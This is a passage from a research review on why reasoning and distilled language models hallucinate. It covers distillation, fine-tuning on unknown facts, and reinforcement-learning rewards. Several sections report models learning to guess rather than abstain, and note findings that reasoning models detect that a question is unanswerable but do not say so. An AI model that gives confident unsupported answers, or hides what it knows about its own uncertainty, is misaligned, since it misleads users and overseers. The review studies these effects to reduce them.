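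This is good evidence that the training method matters when the starting model and data are the same. It also fits the idea that a model can store facts it fails to produce. But the fine-tuned models learned to give short answers rather than reproduce a teacher's traces, so the experiment did not test distillation. The test also contained only questions the model had been getting wrong, so its score could not fall, and the experiment can't show whether training made the model forget anything or invent more answers.

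### Does reasoning training erase facts?

One possible explanation for the losses in the twelve pairs is that heavy retraining overwrites stored knowledge, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If so, the models whose parameters changed most should have lost most. Yao and colleagues checked this in four models by averaging the absolute change over all parameters:

$$\text{average change} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} |\theta_i - \theta_{i,b}|$$

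Here $\theta_i$ is a parameter in the reasoning model, $\theta_{i,b}$ is the same parameter in its base model, and $N$ is the number of parameters. The table gives each result as a multiple of the smallest.

| Reasoning model | Average change, relative to DeepMath-Zero | SimpleQA, points | TriviaQA, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero | 1 | +0.6 | −20.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | −2.6 | +1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 84 | +0.1 | −5.7 |
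| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 288 | +0.6 | +2.7 |

The model that changed most improved on both tests, and the one that changed least had by far the largest loss, so the amount of change doesn't explain the losses. Yao and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that too little change, rather than too much, might cause hallucination, but this is hard to reconcile with their own discussion, and four models from different families are too few to test it. An average over all parameters also can't show whether training altered the ones that store facts.

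Zhang and colleagues instead compared the internal activations of several versions of Qwen2.5-32B with those of the base model, using 100 questions about medical codes and 100 statements giving the answers. A similarity of 1 means that the activations point in the same direction. The instruct model scored 0.97 for questions and 0.98 for statements, and the distilled model scored 0.81 and 0.89. Distillation changed the activations much more than instruction tuning did, but both changed them more for questions than for statements. This suggests that the distilled model still stores some of the missing facts but has trouble retrieving them, though similar activations are only indirect evidence of intact knowledge.

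### Size and training when there is no right answer

Questions about things that don't exist test whether a model invents answers, separately from how much it knows, because the only good response is to abstain or say that the thing is unknown. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 nonexistent terms and names, including "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", by recombining parts of real ones. They removed any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and counted every response that did not abstain as a hallucination.

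Among six widely used models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the hallucination rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, a tenfold difference that model size can't explain. Jung and Gonen also tested five sizes of Qwen3, two of Llama, and reasoning models including R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The larger models and the reasoning models often did no better at abstaining than smaller general-purpose ones. A low rate on this test doesn't always mean good judgment, since the models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real ones.

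Reasoning training may still affect small models more in some settings. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) reports how often models invented tool calls. When no tool was available, the rate was 3.4% for the instruct version of Qwen3-4B and 29.4% for the reasoning version, compared with 3.7% and 6.1% for Qwen3-235B. When the models had an unsuitable tool instead, the reasoning version's rate was 7 to 8 points higher at both sizes.

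## What does a student model learn from a teacher's reasoning traces?

All five distilled models that Yao and colleagues tested lost accuracy on average, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost the most. One possible reason is that a student learns to answer like its teacher without learning everything the teacher knows. For example, a teacher as large as R1 may well recall who taught an obscure composer. A small student trained to write like R1 will also name someone, even if it never learned the right name. If so, distillation could increase invented answers without erasing anything the student already knew.

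### How DeepSeek trained its students

DeepSeek trained its student models on the same 804,745 examples as R1. The reasoning traces came from an unfinished version of R1. To keep only correct responses, the team used V3 to compare an answer with a reference answer when no simple rule could check it. The team also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

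Many of the general examples came from V3's own fine-tuning data. They include factual questions, and for some tasks V3 wrote a trace before the answer. These examples make up 22% of the collection but only 6% of its text.

| Subject | Examples | Average length, tokens | Share of examples, % | Share of text, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 49 | 56 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 26 | 36 |
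| Science and technology | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1 | 1 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1 | 1 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 22 | 6 |

DeepSeek trained six student models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on this collection. It had selected the responses for correctness, whether or not a particular student had the knowledge needed to answer. "I don't know" doesn't match any reference answer, so few if any of the 627,000 reasoning examples that passed the filter can end that way.

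Each student was trained on the collection two or three times and had no reinforcement learning afterwards, whereas R1 had another round of it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for several versions of the model on SimpleQA and a similar test in Chinese.

| Version | Training | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 30.3 | 66.4 |
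| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand traces | 17.8 | 58.8 |
| Dev2 | Dev1 plus reinforcement learning | 28.2 | 64.2 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples | 24.9 | 66.9 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus reinforcement learning | 30.1 | 63.7 |

The most useful version here is Dev3, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning V3's base model on the same examples as the students. It is in effect a distilled model with the teacher's own stored knowledge. Dev3 got 24.9% of SimpleQA right, the same as DeepSeek reports for V3, while the distilled Llama-8B lost almost half its right answers on that test. This difference fits the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence because the two models also differ enormously in size.

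The last round of reinforcement learning raised the SimpleQA score by 5.2 points and lowered the Chinese test score by 3.2. DeepSeek's figures count only correct answers, so they can't show whether Dev3 guessed more often than R1. Hu and colleagues review studies in which reinforcement learning partly repaired the damage that supervised fine-tuning had done in subjects it didn't cover. The distilled models had no reinforcement learning stage that could have done the same.

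### One trace, two models

Suppose a training question is "Who taught composition to Halvard Brekke?", where Brekke is an invented composer. R1 writes that Brekke studied in Leipzig in the 1920s, suggests Reiter as the teacher, adds "wait, Reiter taught the organ" and gives Otto Lindner as its final answer. The answer is correct, so the example passes the filter.

R1 could write this because it had stored the fact. The student has to reproduce the same text with no information about Brekke in its parameters. Fine-tuning measures how much probability the student gives to each word the teacher wrote, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the whole name counts as one word, the loss at that point is

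$$-\ln(q \times k) = -\ln q - \ln k$$

Here $q$ is the probability that the student names someone instead of answering "I don't know", and $k$ is the probability that it picks Lindner if it names someone. If $q$ is 40% and the student spreads its guesses evenly over 1,000 plausible names, then $k$ is 0.1%, the first part of the loss is about 0.9, and the second is about 6.9.

Training can remove the first part by pushing $q$ towards 100%, which also lowers the loss on every other example where the teacher names a person. It can reduce the second part only by teaching the student about Lindner, which helps with very few other questions. The student can therefore learn to give a name long before it learns which one.

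A teacher that sometimes abstains would help only a little. Suppose it declines a share $a$ of such questions, and the student can't tell which ones. The average loss from the choice between answering and declining is

$$-(1 - a)\ln q - a \ln(1 - q)$$

which is lowest when $q = 1 - a$. If the teacher declines 5% of the questions, the student learns to answer 95% of them, even if it knows only a fifth of the answers. It has copied how often the teacher lacks an answer, which is much less often than it lacks one itself.

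Leo Gao's *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), which predates reasoning models, argues that learning from human demonstrations can make a model overconfident. When the human knows something the model doesn't, the model guesses and then acts "as confidently as if it had actually observed that info", and its output doesn't show that it guessed. Gao expected reinforcement learning to counteract this, because an overconfident model earns less reward, but warned that a badly designed reward causes other problems.

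OpenAI co-founder John Schulman later applied the argument to small models trained on ChatGPT's output, such as Alpaca. According to The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open source models*, he also saw reinforcement learning as one way to correct the habit.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

The best experiments on this mechanism used ordinary fine-tuning, with short answers and no reasoning traces. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) first tested which questions Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer. They asked each question with ten different prompts, collected 17 answers per prompt, and classed the fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. About 36% of the facts in their data were unknown.

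They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size but different composition, and tested it on other questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers at the best stopping point (usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes. "Well-known" facts are those for which the original model's most likely answer was right in every prompt.

| Facts in the fine-tuning set | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
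|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes recalled | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model got 44% of the well-known test questions wrong. The training data didn't contradict the correct answers, because it covered different questions. Training could even hurt performance on other kinds of question, such as when learning where unfamiliar places are made the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model was learning to produce answers without knowledge to support them.

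The harm came late because the model learned unknown facts slowly. At the best stopping point it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. In a regression over all the training runs, accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every tenth of the data that consisted of unknown facts the model had learned, and rose by about 0.7 points for every tenth that consisted of known ones.

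In a further experiment, the team trained the model on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, but changed the answer for every unknown fact to "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Right answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%. Both runs used the same questions and starting model, so the difference came from the answers the team supplied for the unknown facts.

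Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model can't answer a question, it gives the kind of response it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The answers to familiar questions were spread over A, B, C and D, but the answer to every unfamiliar one was B or C. On new questions, the model's answers moved towards an even split between B and C as the questions became less familiar.

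In a repeat of the test with TriviaQA, a model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions, increasingly abstained instead. A third model was trained with just as many "I don't know" answers, but on questions chosen without regard to familiarity. It learned to abstain, but did so about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

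None of this involved a teacher model. The closest case is an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), which Gekhman and colleagues describe. One model was trained on responses from a pretrained model, and another on responses from a version of that pretrained model that could look things up. The model trained on the looked-up responses became less factual. The hypothesis predicts this result for a student that learns from better-informed text but can't look anything up itself.

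Learning new facts may also cause errors more directly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work by Sun and colleagues in which names a model had just learned became more likely to appear even in unrelated contexts. A student might therefore answer a question with an unrelated name from its training data, which is a different fault from a general tendency to guess.

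### Imitating ChatGPT

Several groups tried to copy ChatGPT in 2023 by fine-tuning small open models on its responses. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this approach by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations users posted online. About 70 paid raters then compared responses from the imitation models and ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and judged roughly 70% of the imitation models' responses to be as good or better.

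On Natural Questions, however, an automatic test of facts from Wikipedia, the imitation models did no better than the models they started from, and accuracy began to fall as the team added more ChatGPT text. Scores rose steadily with the size of the starting model. In one example, the team asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another. The imitation model copied ChatGPT's layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong.

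This is good evidence that a student can learn a teacher's confident style without gaining the teacher's knowledge, and that raters may not notice. However, ChatGPT's responses had no reasoning traces. Gudibande and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 6,000 factual questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions test, but students trained on these did improve a lot on that test and came close to ChatGPT's accuracy.

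Factual answers from a better-informed teacher don't seem to always do harm. If they did, this training should have been the most harmful of all. The PaLM results suggest an explanation, which is that many of the 6,000 questions may have been about facts the students had already stored. Such examples help a model use what it knows. The score also counts only right answers, so it doesn't measure whether the students guessed more when they didn't know.

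### What goes wrong inside the traces

Yao and colleagues checked the traces behind wrong answers for two faults. In what they call flaw repetition, the model keeps rewording the same mistaken idea, sometimes until it runs out of space. In a think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the one reached in the trace. They used another model, Qwen3-32B, to judge whether each fault was present. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers with each fault.

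| Model | Training | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 17.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 9.7 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

It is unclear which distilled model these figures describe. The paper's table lists the 7B model, but according to the text, the wrong answers came from the 32B model. If it was the 7B model, GLM-4-Z1-32B is a poor comparison because it is more than four times as large.

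The distilled model repeated itself two to three times as often as the GLM model, but its rate of mismatches was about the same. Neither fault explains much of its hallucination, since at least 80% of its wrong answers on each test had neither. In most cases the model apparently reasoned to a wrong answer and then gave it, as one would expect if its stored knowledge lacked the right one.

In the paper's example of a mismatch, the 32B model was asked which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers, a 1920s jazz band. In its trace, the model chose Freddie Keppard but wrote that it was "not entirely confident". Its final answer named Fred Hager instead, with no sign of doubt. The student had learned to write hesitant phrases in its trace, but they had no effect on what it told the user. Yao and colleagues list Keppard as correct, but the Red Hot Peppers were Jelly Roll Morton's band, so both names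 are wrong.

Traces can also contain false statements that the model later corrects. DeepSeek's filter checked only final answers, so these statements could remain in the training data, and fine-tuning teaches a student to reproduce every word of a trace. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, show why this might matter, although they studied reinforcement learning rather than distillation. They trained six open models on factual questions and extracted false statements from traces that had led to correct answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and checked whether the model became more likely to pick the false option.

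After training that rewarded the false statements, the models picked them 4.8 percentage points more often. For false statements from questions outside the training data, the increase was only 0.2 points. On TriviaQA, whether the model had retracted the statement in the same trace made almost no difference. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences in the traces contained a false statement, so a model could learn many errors this way. But choosing an option from a list is easier than inventing it, and Atmakuru and Goyal caution that their scores don't measure how often a model would produce the false statement unprompted.

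### Does this explain the R1 students?

The strongest objection to the hypothesis is that DeepSeek's training data contain little of the material it depends on. More than 90% of the text is mathematics and code, where the student can work out many steps from the question. Only some of the general examples require facts, and only some of those facts would be new to a given student, so examples like the Brekke trace may be rare.

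The mathematics traces could still have an effect, because they always end in a specific answer. A student trained on hundreds of thousands of them may learn to give one to every question, including questions about people. That would also make it guess more, but the cause would be a lack of examples of abstention, so removing unfamiliar facts from the data wouldn't help.

Another reason for caution is that DeepSeek's students saw each example two or three times, whereas PaLM 2-S lost accuracy only after many more passes, once it had learned the unknown facts. The students probably learned few of the new facts in their examples. But by the calculation above, a model can become more likely to give a name even if it doesn't learn the fact. The main PaLM experiments couldn't detect this because the model answered every question.

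Distilled models also learn to express doubt. R1's traces are full of "wait" and second thoughts, and a student that reproduces them might detect more of its own mistakes. How much this helps depends on where the doubt appears. R1's traces express doubt on questions that are hard for R1, which will overlap with those that are hard for an 8-billion-parameter model, but R1 also recalled without hesitation many facts that the smaller model may not have learned. The third model in the TriviaQA experiment by Kang and colleagues is an extreme case of this mismatch, since its "I don't know" training examples were unrelated to what it had learned.

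On-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects the student's own responses, might reduce hallucination but probably wouldn't eliminate it. If the student writes a wrong name, the correction favors the right one. But a teacher that knows the answer assigns little probability to "I don't know", so the student would still learn to give a name even when it doesn't know the right one.

Developers could instead filter the examples by what the student knows. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown facts from their data, long training did little harm, and the model lost almost no accuracy at the best stopping point. They add that Meta matched Llama 3's fine-tuning examples to what the model had already learned. Filtering reasoning traces this way would be harder because a trace can mention dozens of facts. In the PaLM study, Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers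 to classify questions that each had one short answer.

The experiments described here support separate parts of the hypothesis, but none tests all of it on reasoning traces. A direct test would first establish which facts a student knows, then train three copies of the student on the same mathematics and code, plus factual traces from a stronger teacher. The first copy would get all the factual traces, the second only those about facts it already knew, and the third all of them, but with "I don't know" as the ending wherever it lacked the fact. If the hypothesis is right, the first copy should give more wrong answers than the second to new questions about facts it lacks. If both guess equally often and only the third abstains, the guessing is more likely due to training data that rarely show a model declining to answer.

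## Does reinforcement learning for reasoning encourage guessing?

Reinforcement learning encourages guessing when the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, because guessing sometimes earns the reward and abstaining never does. Several groups have found that models abstain less after this kind of training. Most of them tested models on questions that have no answer, so it is less certain how much the training contributes to invented facts such as birthdays and award winners.

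### One group of responses in numbers

DeepSeek's procedure for R1 scores each response against the other responses to the same question. Suppose a model is asked when Halvard Brekke, the invented composer, finished his second string quartet, and it has not stored the year. It writes eight responses. One gives the right year, 1931, by chance, five give other years, and two end in "I don't know". If the right year earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The last two columns show how this changes if a wrong answer loses a point.

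| Response | Number | Reward | Normalized reward | Reward with penalty | Normalized reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right year, by luck | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +2.12 |
| Wrong year | 5 | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.71 |

Without the penalty, the lucky guess gets as much credit as a recalled fact would, and a wrong year scores no lower than an abstention. The six responses that name a year have a combined score of +0.76, and the two abstentions have a combined score of −0.76, so the update makes the model more likely to name a year. The same happens in any group with at least one right answer and one abstention, because the scores add up to zero and every abstention has a negative score.

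If none of the eight responses is right, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Some groups can therefore make abstaining less likely, but none can make it more likely, even on questions the model can't answer. This does little harm in mathematics, where every training problem has an answer and a model that keeps trying may find it. It becomes a problem if the habit of always attempting an answer carries over to questions that depend on stored knowledge.

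*TruthRL* (2025) trained models with both kinds of reward. With the two-level reward, abstention quickly fell to nearly zero. With a three-level reward that ranked abstaining above a wrong answer, the models kept abstaining on a meaningful share of questions. In a pilot study for *KARL* (2026), which used a two-level reward on factual questions, the groups with the most influence on learning to abstain contained only wrong answers and abstentions. A two-level reward gives no signal in those groups.

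A penalty for wrong answers discourages guessing only if it is large enough. As on a test that deducts points for wrong answers, answering still scores higher on average than abstaining if the penalty is less than $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's chance of being right.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) tests this on grade-school word problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model got 70.1% of its attempted answers right, which puts the threshold penalty at 2.34. Before training, it abstained on 2% of the test problems. After 100 steps with a penalty of about 0.6, it abstained on 1% in one run and 3% in another, and with a penalty of 1.9, on 3%. At 2.9, just above the threshold, it still answered 94%. At 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had previously solved eight times out of eight. The model had learned a single policy for all problems instead of continuing to answer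 the ones it could solve.

### Refusals on unanswerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the loss of abstention directly. They started from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unsolvable by deleting a necessary fact, making one vague, adding an impossible condition, referring to something the problem never mentions, or removing the question. One altered problem asks for a suitable number of words for a speech lasting between 30 and 45 minutes, which can't be worked out without the speaking rate. Two of the researchers checked 300 altered problems and judged 87% of the changes correct. The test set consisted of 246 problems that people had verified.

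They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the original problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but since all the original problems were solvable, that reply never earned a reward. They then repeated the training with a tenth of the problems replaced by unsolvable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model refused, first after standard training and then after mixed training.

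| Model | Word problems | Altered competition problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 16 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 73 | 1 → 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 2 → 90 | 9 → 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 0 → 75 | 1 → 70 |

Shi and colleagues report that standard training could cut refusal rates by more than 80%. This is a relative fall from a low starting point, since the models refused at most about 20% of the unanswerable questions on average before training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterward, a fall of 73%.

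Both runs used the same models and algorithm, but three of the four models began refusing most unanswerable questions in the mixed training, where refusing could earn a reward. This suggests that the guessing comes from the reward and the choice of problems rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The smallest model hardly changed until unsolvable problems made up 30% of its training data, but it was also the only one specialized in mathematics, so its size may not be the reason.

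Two features of the test limit what we can conclude about hallucination. First, the team counted a response as a refusal only if the final answer was "I don't know", so a model that correctly wrote "not enough information" would have failed. Second, the factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, have no known answer, and the team tested answerable questions only in mathematics. A model could score 100% on the factual questions by refusing them all, so the near-perfect scores after mixed training don't show that the models could distinguish facts they had stored from facts they lacked.

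*AbstentionBench* (2025) follows one series of models, Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. Abstention was worse after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards than after the stage just before it. But on questions that left out necessary context, abstention fell most sharply earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is therefore one of at least two stages that can teach a model to answer when it should abstain.

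Finished reasoning models show a similar weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven of them with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that the reasoning models tend to be worse at abstaining, even though they often identify the missing information early in the trace. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but don't report this in their answers. Both findings fit a reward that trains a model to answer anyway. Obscure facts are a harder case, though, because the question about Brekke's quartet is complete, so there is no missing information for the model to detect.

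In their survey, Yu and colleagues say that several compatible findings support the claim that rewards favor answering, but that no decisive test has confirmed it yet. Such a test would randomly assign different rewards to copies of one base model, then measure false answers and unnecessary abstentions on the same questions.

### Li and Ng's three causes

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (Li and Ng, NeurIPS 2025) proposes three ways in which a two-level reward could cause hallucination and gives a theorem for each.

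The first cause is noisy updates. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a right answer produces an update and a wrong one produces none. If $p$ is the chance of a right answer and $v$ the update it produces, the average update is $pv$ and its variance is

$$p(1 - p)\,\lVert v \rVert^2$$

When $p$ is small, this variance is extremely high only relative to the average update, though Li and Ng call it extremely high. The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 when $p$ is 50% to about 0.01 when $p$ is 1%, while the typical deviation relative to the average update, $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, rises from 1 to about 10. At 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 responses would contain no right answer. The theorem explains why learning from hard questions is erratic, but it doesn't show that erratic learning produces false statements, and it leaves out the group normalization that DeepSeek and others use.

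The second cause is randomness. A model that always gives the same answer can't discover a better one, so Li and Ng argue that training must keep the model's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible responses) above some minimum. More varied responses would then include more false ones. But the proof derives this minimum by assuming that every unexplored response keeps at least a small probability, so it shows what successful exploration would need rather than what happens in training. In practice entropy tends to fall, which may be as much of a problem as too much randomness. Hu and colleagues review studies in which basic reinforcement learning made entropy collapse, and one of these found that the collapse hurt performance on questions unlike the training data.

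The third cause is that a model can get stuck. If it always gives the same wrong answer, it never earns a reward, so the average update is zero and training doesn't push it towards the right answer. The mathematics is correct, although Li and Ng acknowledge that this "local optimum" is technically a minimum, on a flat plateau where the reward is zero. But real models rarely put all their probability on one response. If the right answer has a 0.1% chance, it will appear in about one in every 63 groups of 16 responses, and training can then reinforce it.

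The same argument applies to a model that always says "I don't know", since it also earns nothing and receives no update. The theorem therefore explains how a false answer can survive training, but not why a model would settle on a false answer instead of an abstention. A better explanation is that lucky guesses earn more reward than abstentions when both appear in the same group.

Li and Ng's experiments also offer limited support for the theory. Four of the six reasoning models they compared were distilled from R1 and had no reinforcement learning of their own, so noisy rewards can't have affected them directly. Li and Ng also read 200 of R1's wrong answers to questions that V3 had answered correctly. Most of the errors came from a false step in the trace, and the next most common was a final answer that didn't match a correct trace. They suspect that rewarding only the final answer leaves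 false steps uncorrected, but the comparison did not test this.

### False statements in rewarded traces

A reward for the final answer applies to the whole response, including anything false in the reasoning trace. If a model writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, retracts this and then correctly names Everest as the world's highest mountain, the training update makes every part of that response more likely. Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether models come to remember such false statements.

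The researchers trained six open models on 3,609 questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and QuALITY. For TriviaQA, they started from models that had already finished their usual training. For QuALITY, which has multiple-choice questions about articles and short books, they first trained base models on the texts themselves, then fine-tuned them to answer questions, and finally applied reinforcement learning. The models wrote eight responses to each question. From one correct response per question, GPT-4.1-mini picked out a false statement, which it checked against the source text or a web search. One of the researchers reviewed 200 of the TriviaQA statements and agreed that 98% were false.

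To measure memory, they tested versions of the model saved during training with a multiple-choice question about each statement, which offered the false statement and three invented alternatives. If version $k$ is the last one saved before the training update on the statement, and version $n$ is the final one, the memorization score is

$$m = \frac{a_{k+1} + a_{k+2} + \dots + a_n}{n - k} - a_k$$

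Here $a_i$ is 1 if version $i$ picks the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the Arizona statement appears between the third and fourth of eight saved versions. If the third version picks another option and four of the five later versions pick Arizona, the score is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. If the third version had already picked Arizona, the score would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The score measures a change in recall, and averaging it over many statements gives a change in percentage points.

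| Model | Memorization, QuALITY | Memorization, TriviaQA | False sentences in traces, QuALITY, % | False sentences in traces, TriviaQA, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.85 | 3.19 | 50 | 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.14 | 3.71 | 51 | 32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.52 | 3.56 | 44 | 27 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.44 | 3.77 | 49 | 29 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 5.11 | 4.24 | 54 | 39 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.88 | 5.58 | 55 | 46 |

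These scores averaged 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for false statements from questions the models never trained on. For statements from responses with a wrong final answer, scores were negative for all six models on TriviaQA and close to zero on QuALITY. Since the models retained false statements mainly when the response had earned a reward, mere repetition during training is an unlikely explanation.

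Memorization was also strongest on the hardest questions, as expected from the way group scores are calculated. If one response in eight is right, its normalized reward is 2.65, but if seven are right, each gets only 0.38. A false statement in a rare success is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly. The model is also most likely to have been guessing on these hard questions.

Smaller models were not consistently more affected. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, had the highest score on both sets. But within the Qwen3 family, the 4B model had the lowest score on TriviaQA and the 30B model had the lowest on QuALITY. Size had a larger effect on the number of errors available to remember. On TriviaQA, 42% of the sentences in Qwen3-4B's correct responses contained a false statement, compared with 27% for Qwen3-14B.

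Retracting a statement hardly helped. On TriviaQA, the average score was 3.8 points for retracted statements and 3.9 for the others. A manual check found that 87% of the "retracted" labels and 91% of the others were correct. Labeling errors would hide part of any real difference, but a large benefit from retraction should still have been visible.

Atmakuru and Goyal then replaced one of the invented options with "None of the above". After a model earned a reward for a response containing the false statement, it chose this option 7.23 percentage points less often on average. This average includes rewarded statements that the model had retracted. For statements from questions outside the training data, the average change was only 0.07 points. Choosing "None of the above" is only a rough substitute for abstaining, because it rejects the listed options without admitting ignorance.

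Choosing from a list of options is easier than unprompted recall, and the invented alternatives may sound less familiar to the model than something it wrote itself. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, only 39 included the true answer among the options. On those questions, the models chose the true answer 27 times before training and 15 times afterward, while choices of the false statement rose from 8 to 14. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the effect doesn't depend on leaving out the right answer.

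The researchers also measured, without using a list of options, how much probability the models gave to the false statements themselves. This probability rose sharply after the rewarded update and stayed higher. The measurement is closer to ordinary use, but it doesn't show how often a user would see one of these errors. It is also unclear how much the result matters for models whose reinforcement learning consists mostly of mathematics and code, where traces contain fewer claims about the world. Where the effect does apply, it seems hard to undo. The models kept the false statements through a second pass over the data, and a common penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the QuALITY score by only about half a point.

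### Factual accuracy can still rise

Reinforcement learning can increase the number of right answers a model gives while also teaching it false ones. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, two passes of reinforcement learning raised accuracy on new questions by an average of 8.9 points on QuALITY and 3.2 on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues tested four models that had undergone both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and all four gave more right answers than their counterparts without reasoning. They attribute this to the reasoning trace, where a model can write out what it knows before it answers.

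Extra guessing could account for some of these gains, since accuracy tests don't penalize wrong guesses. When a scoring rule made GPT-5-mini answer nearly every SimpleQA question, its accuracy rose by about 6 points, more than any of these four models gained on that test. The gain on QuALITY is harder to attribute to extra guessing, because its questions are multiple-choice and a model that always picks an option can't guess more often.

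Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a small model guess. OpenAI used it to train o3-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, yet the first two apparently declined far more questions than o4-mini did. OpenAI has not published how it rewarded abstention for any of the three.

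## Does thinking longer produce more unsupported claims?

Longer reasoning often leads a model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined, and most of these answers are wrong. This doesn't happen in every model, and in a few, wrong answers become rarer. Models usually give more right answers with some reasoning than with none, but the smallest models gain little on obscure facts.

### Reasoning on and off

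Some models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, using the same stored knowledge. Zhao and colleagues compared the two modes in six models on 800 SimpleQA questions, without search. The table gives percentages, first with reasoning off and then with it on. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
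| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 55 → 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 95 → 90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 92 → 91 |

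With reasoning on, only GPT-5 answered more questions and still gave fewer wrong answers. GPT-5 mini gave 42 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but only 7 more right ones, so most of its improvement came from declining to answer. All of Qwen3-8B's improvement came from declining, since its accuracy fell by half a point (four questions out of 800, which could easily be chance). Gemini 2.5 Flash answered many more questions and was wrong about as often when it answered, so it gave more wrong answers overall.

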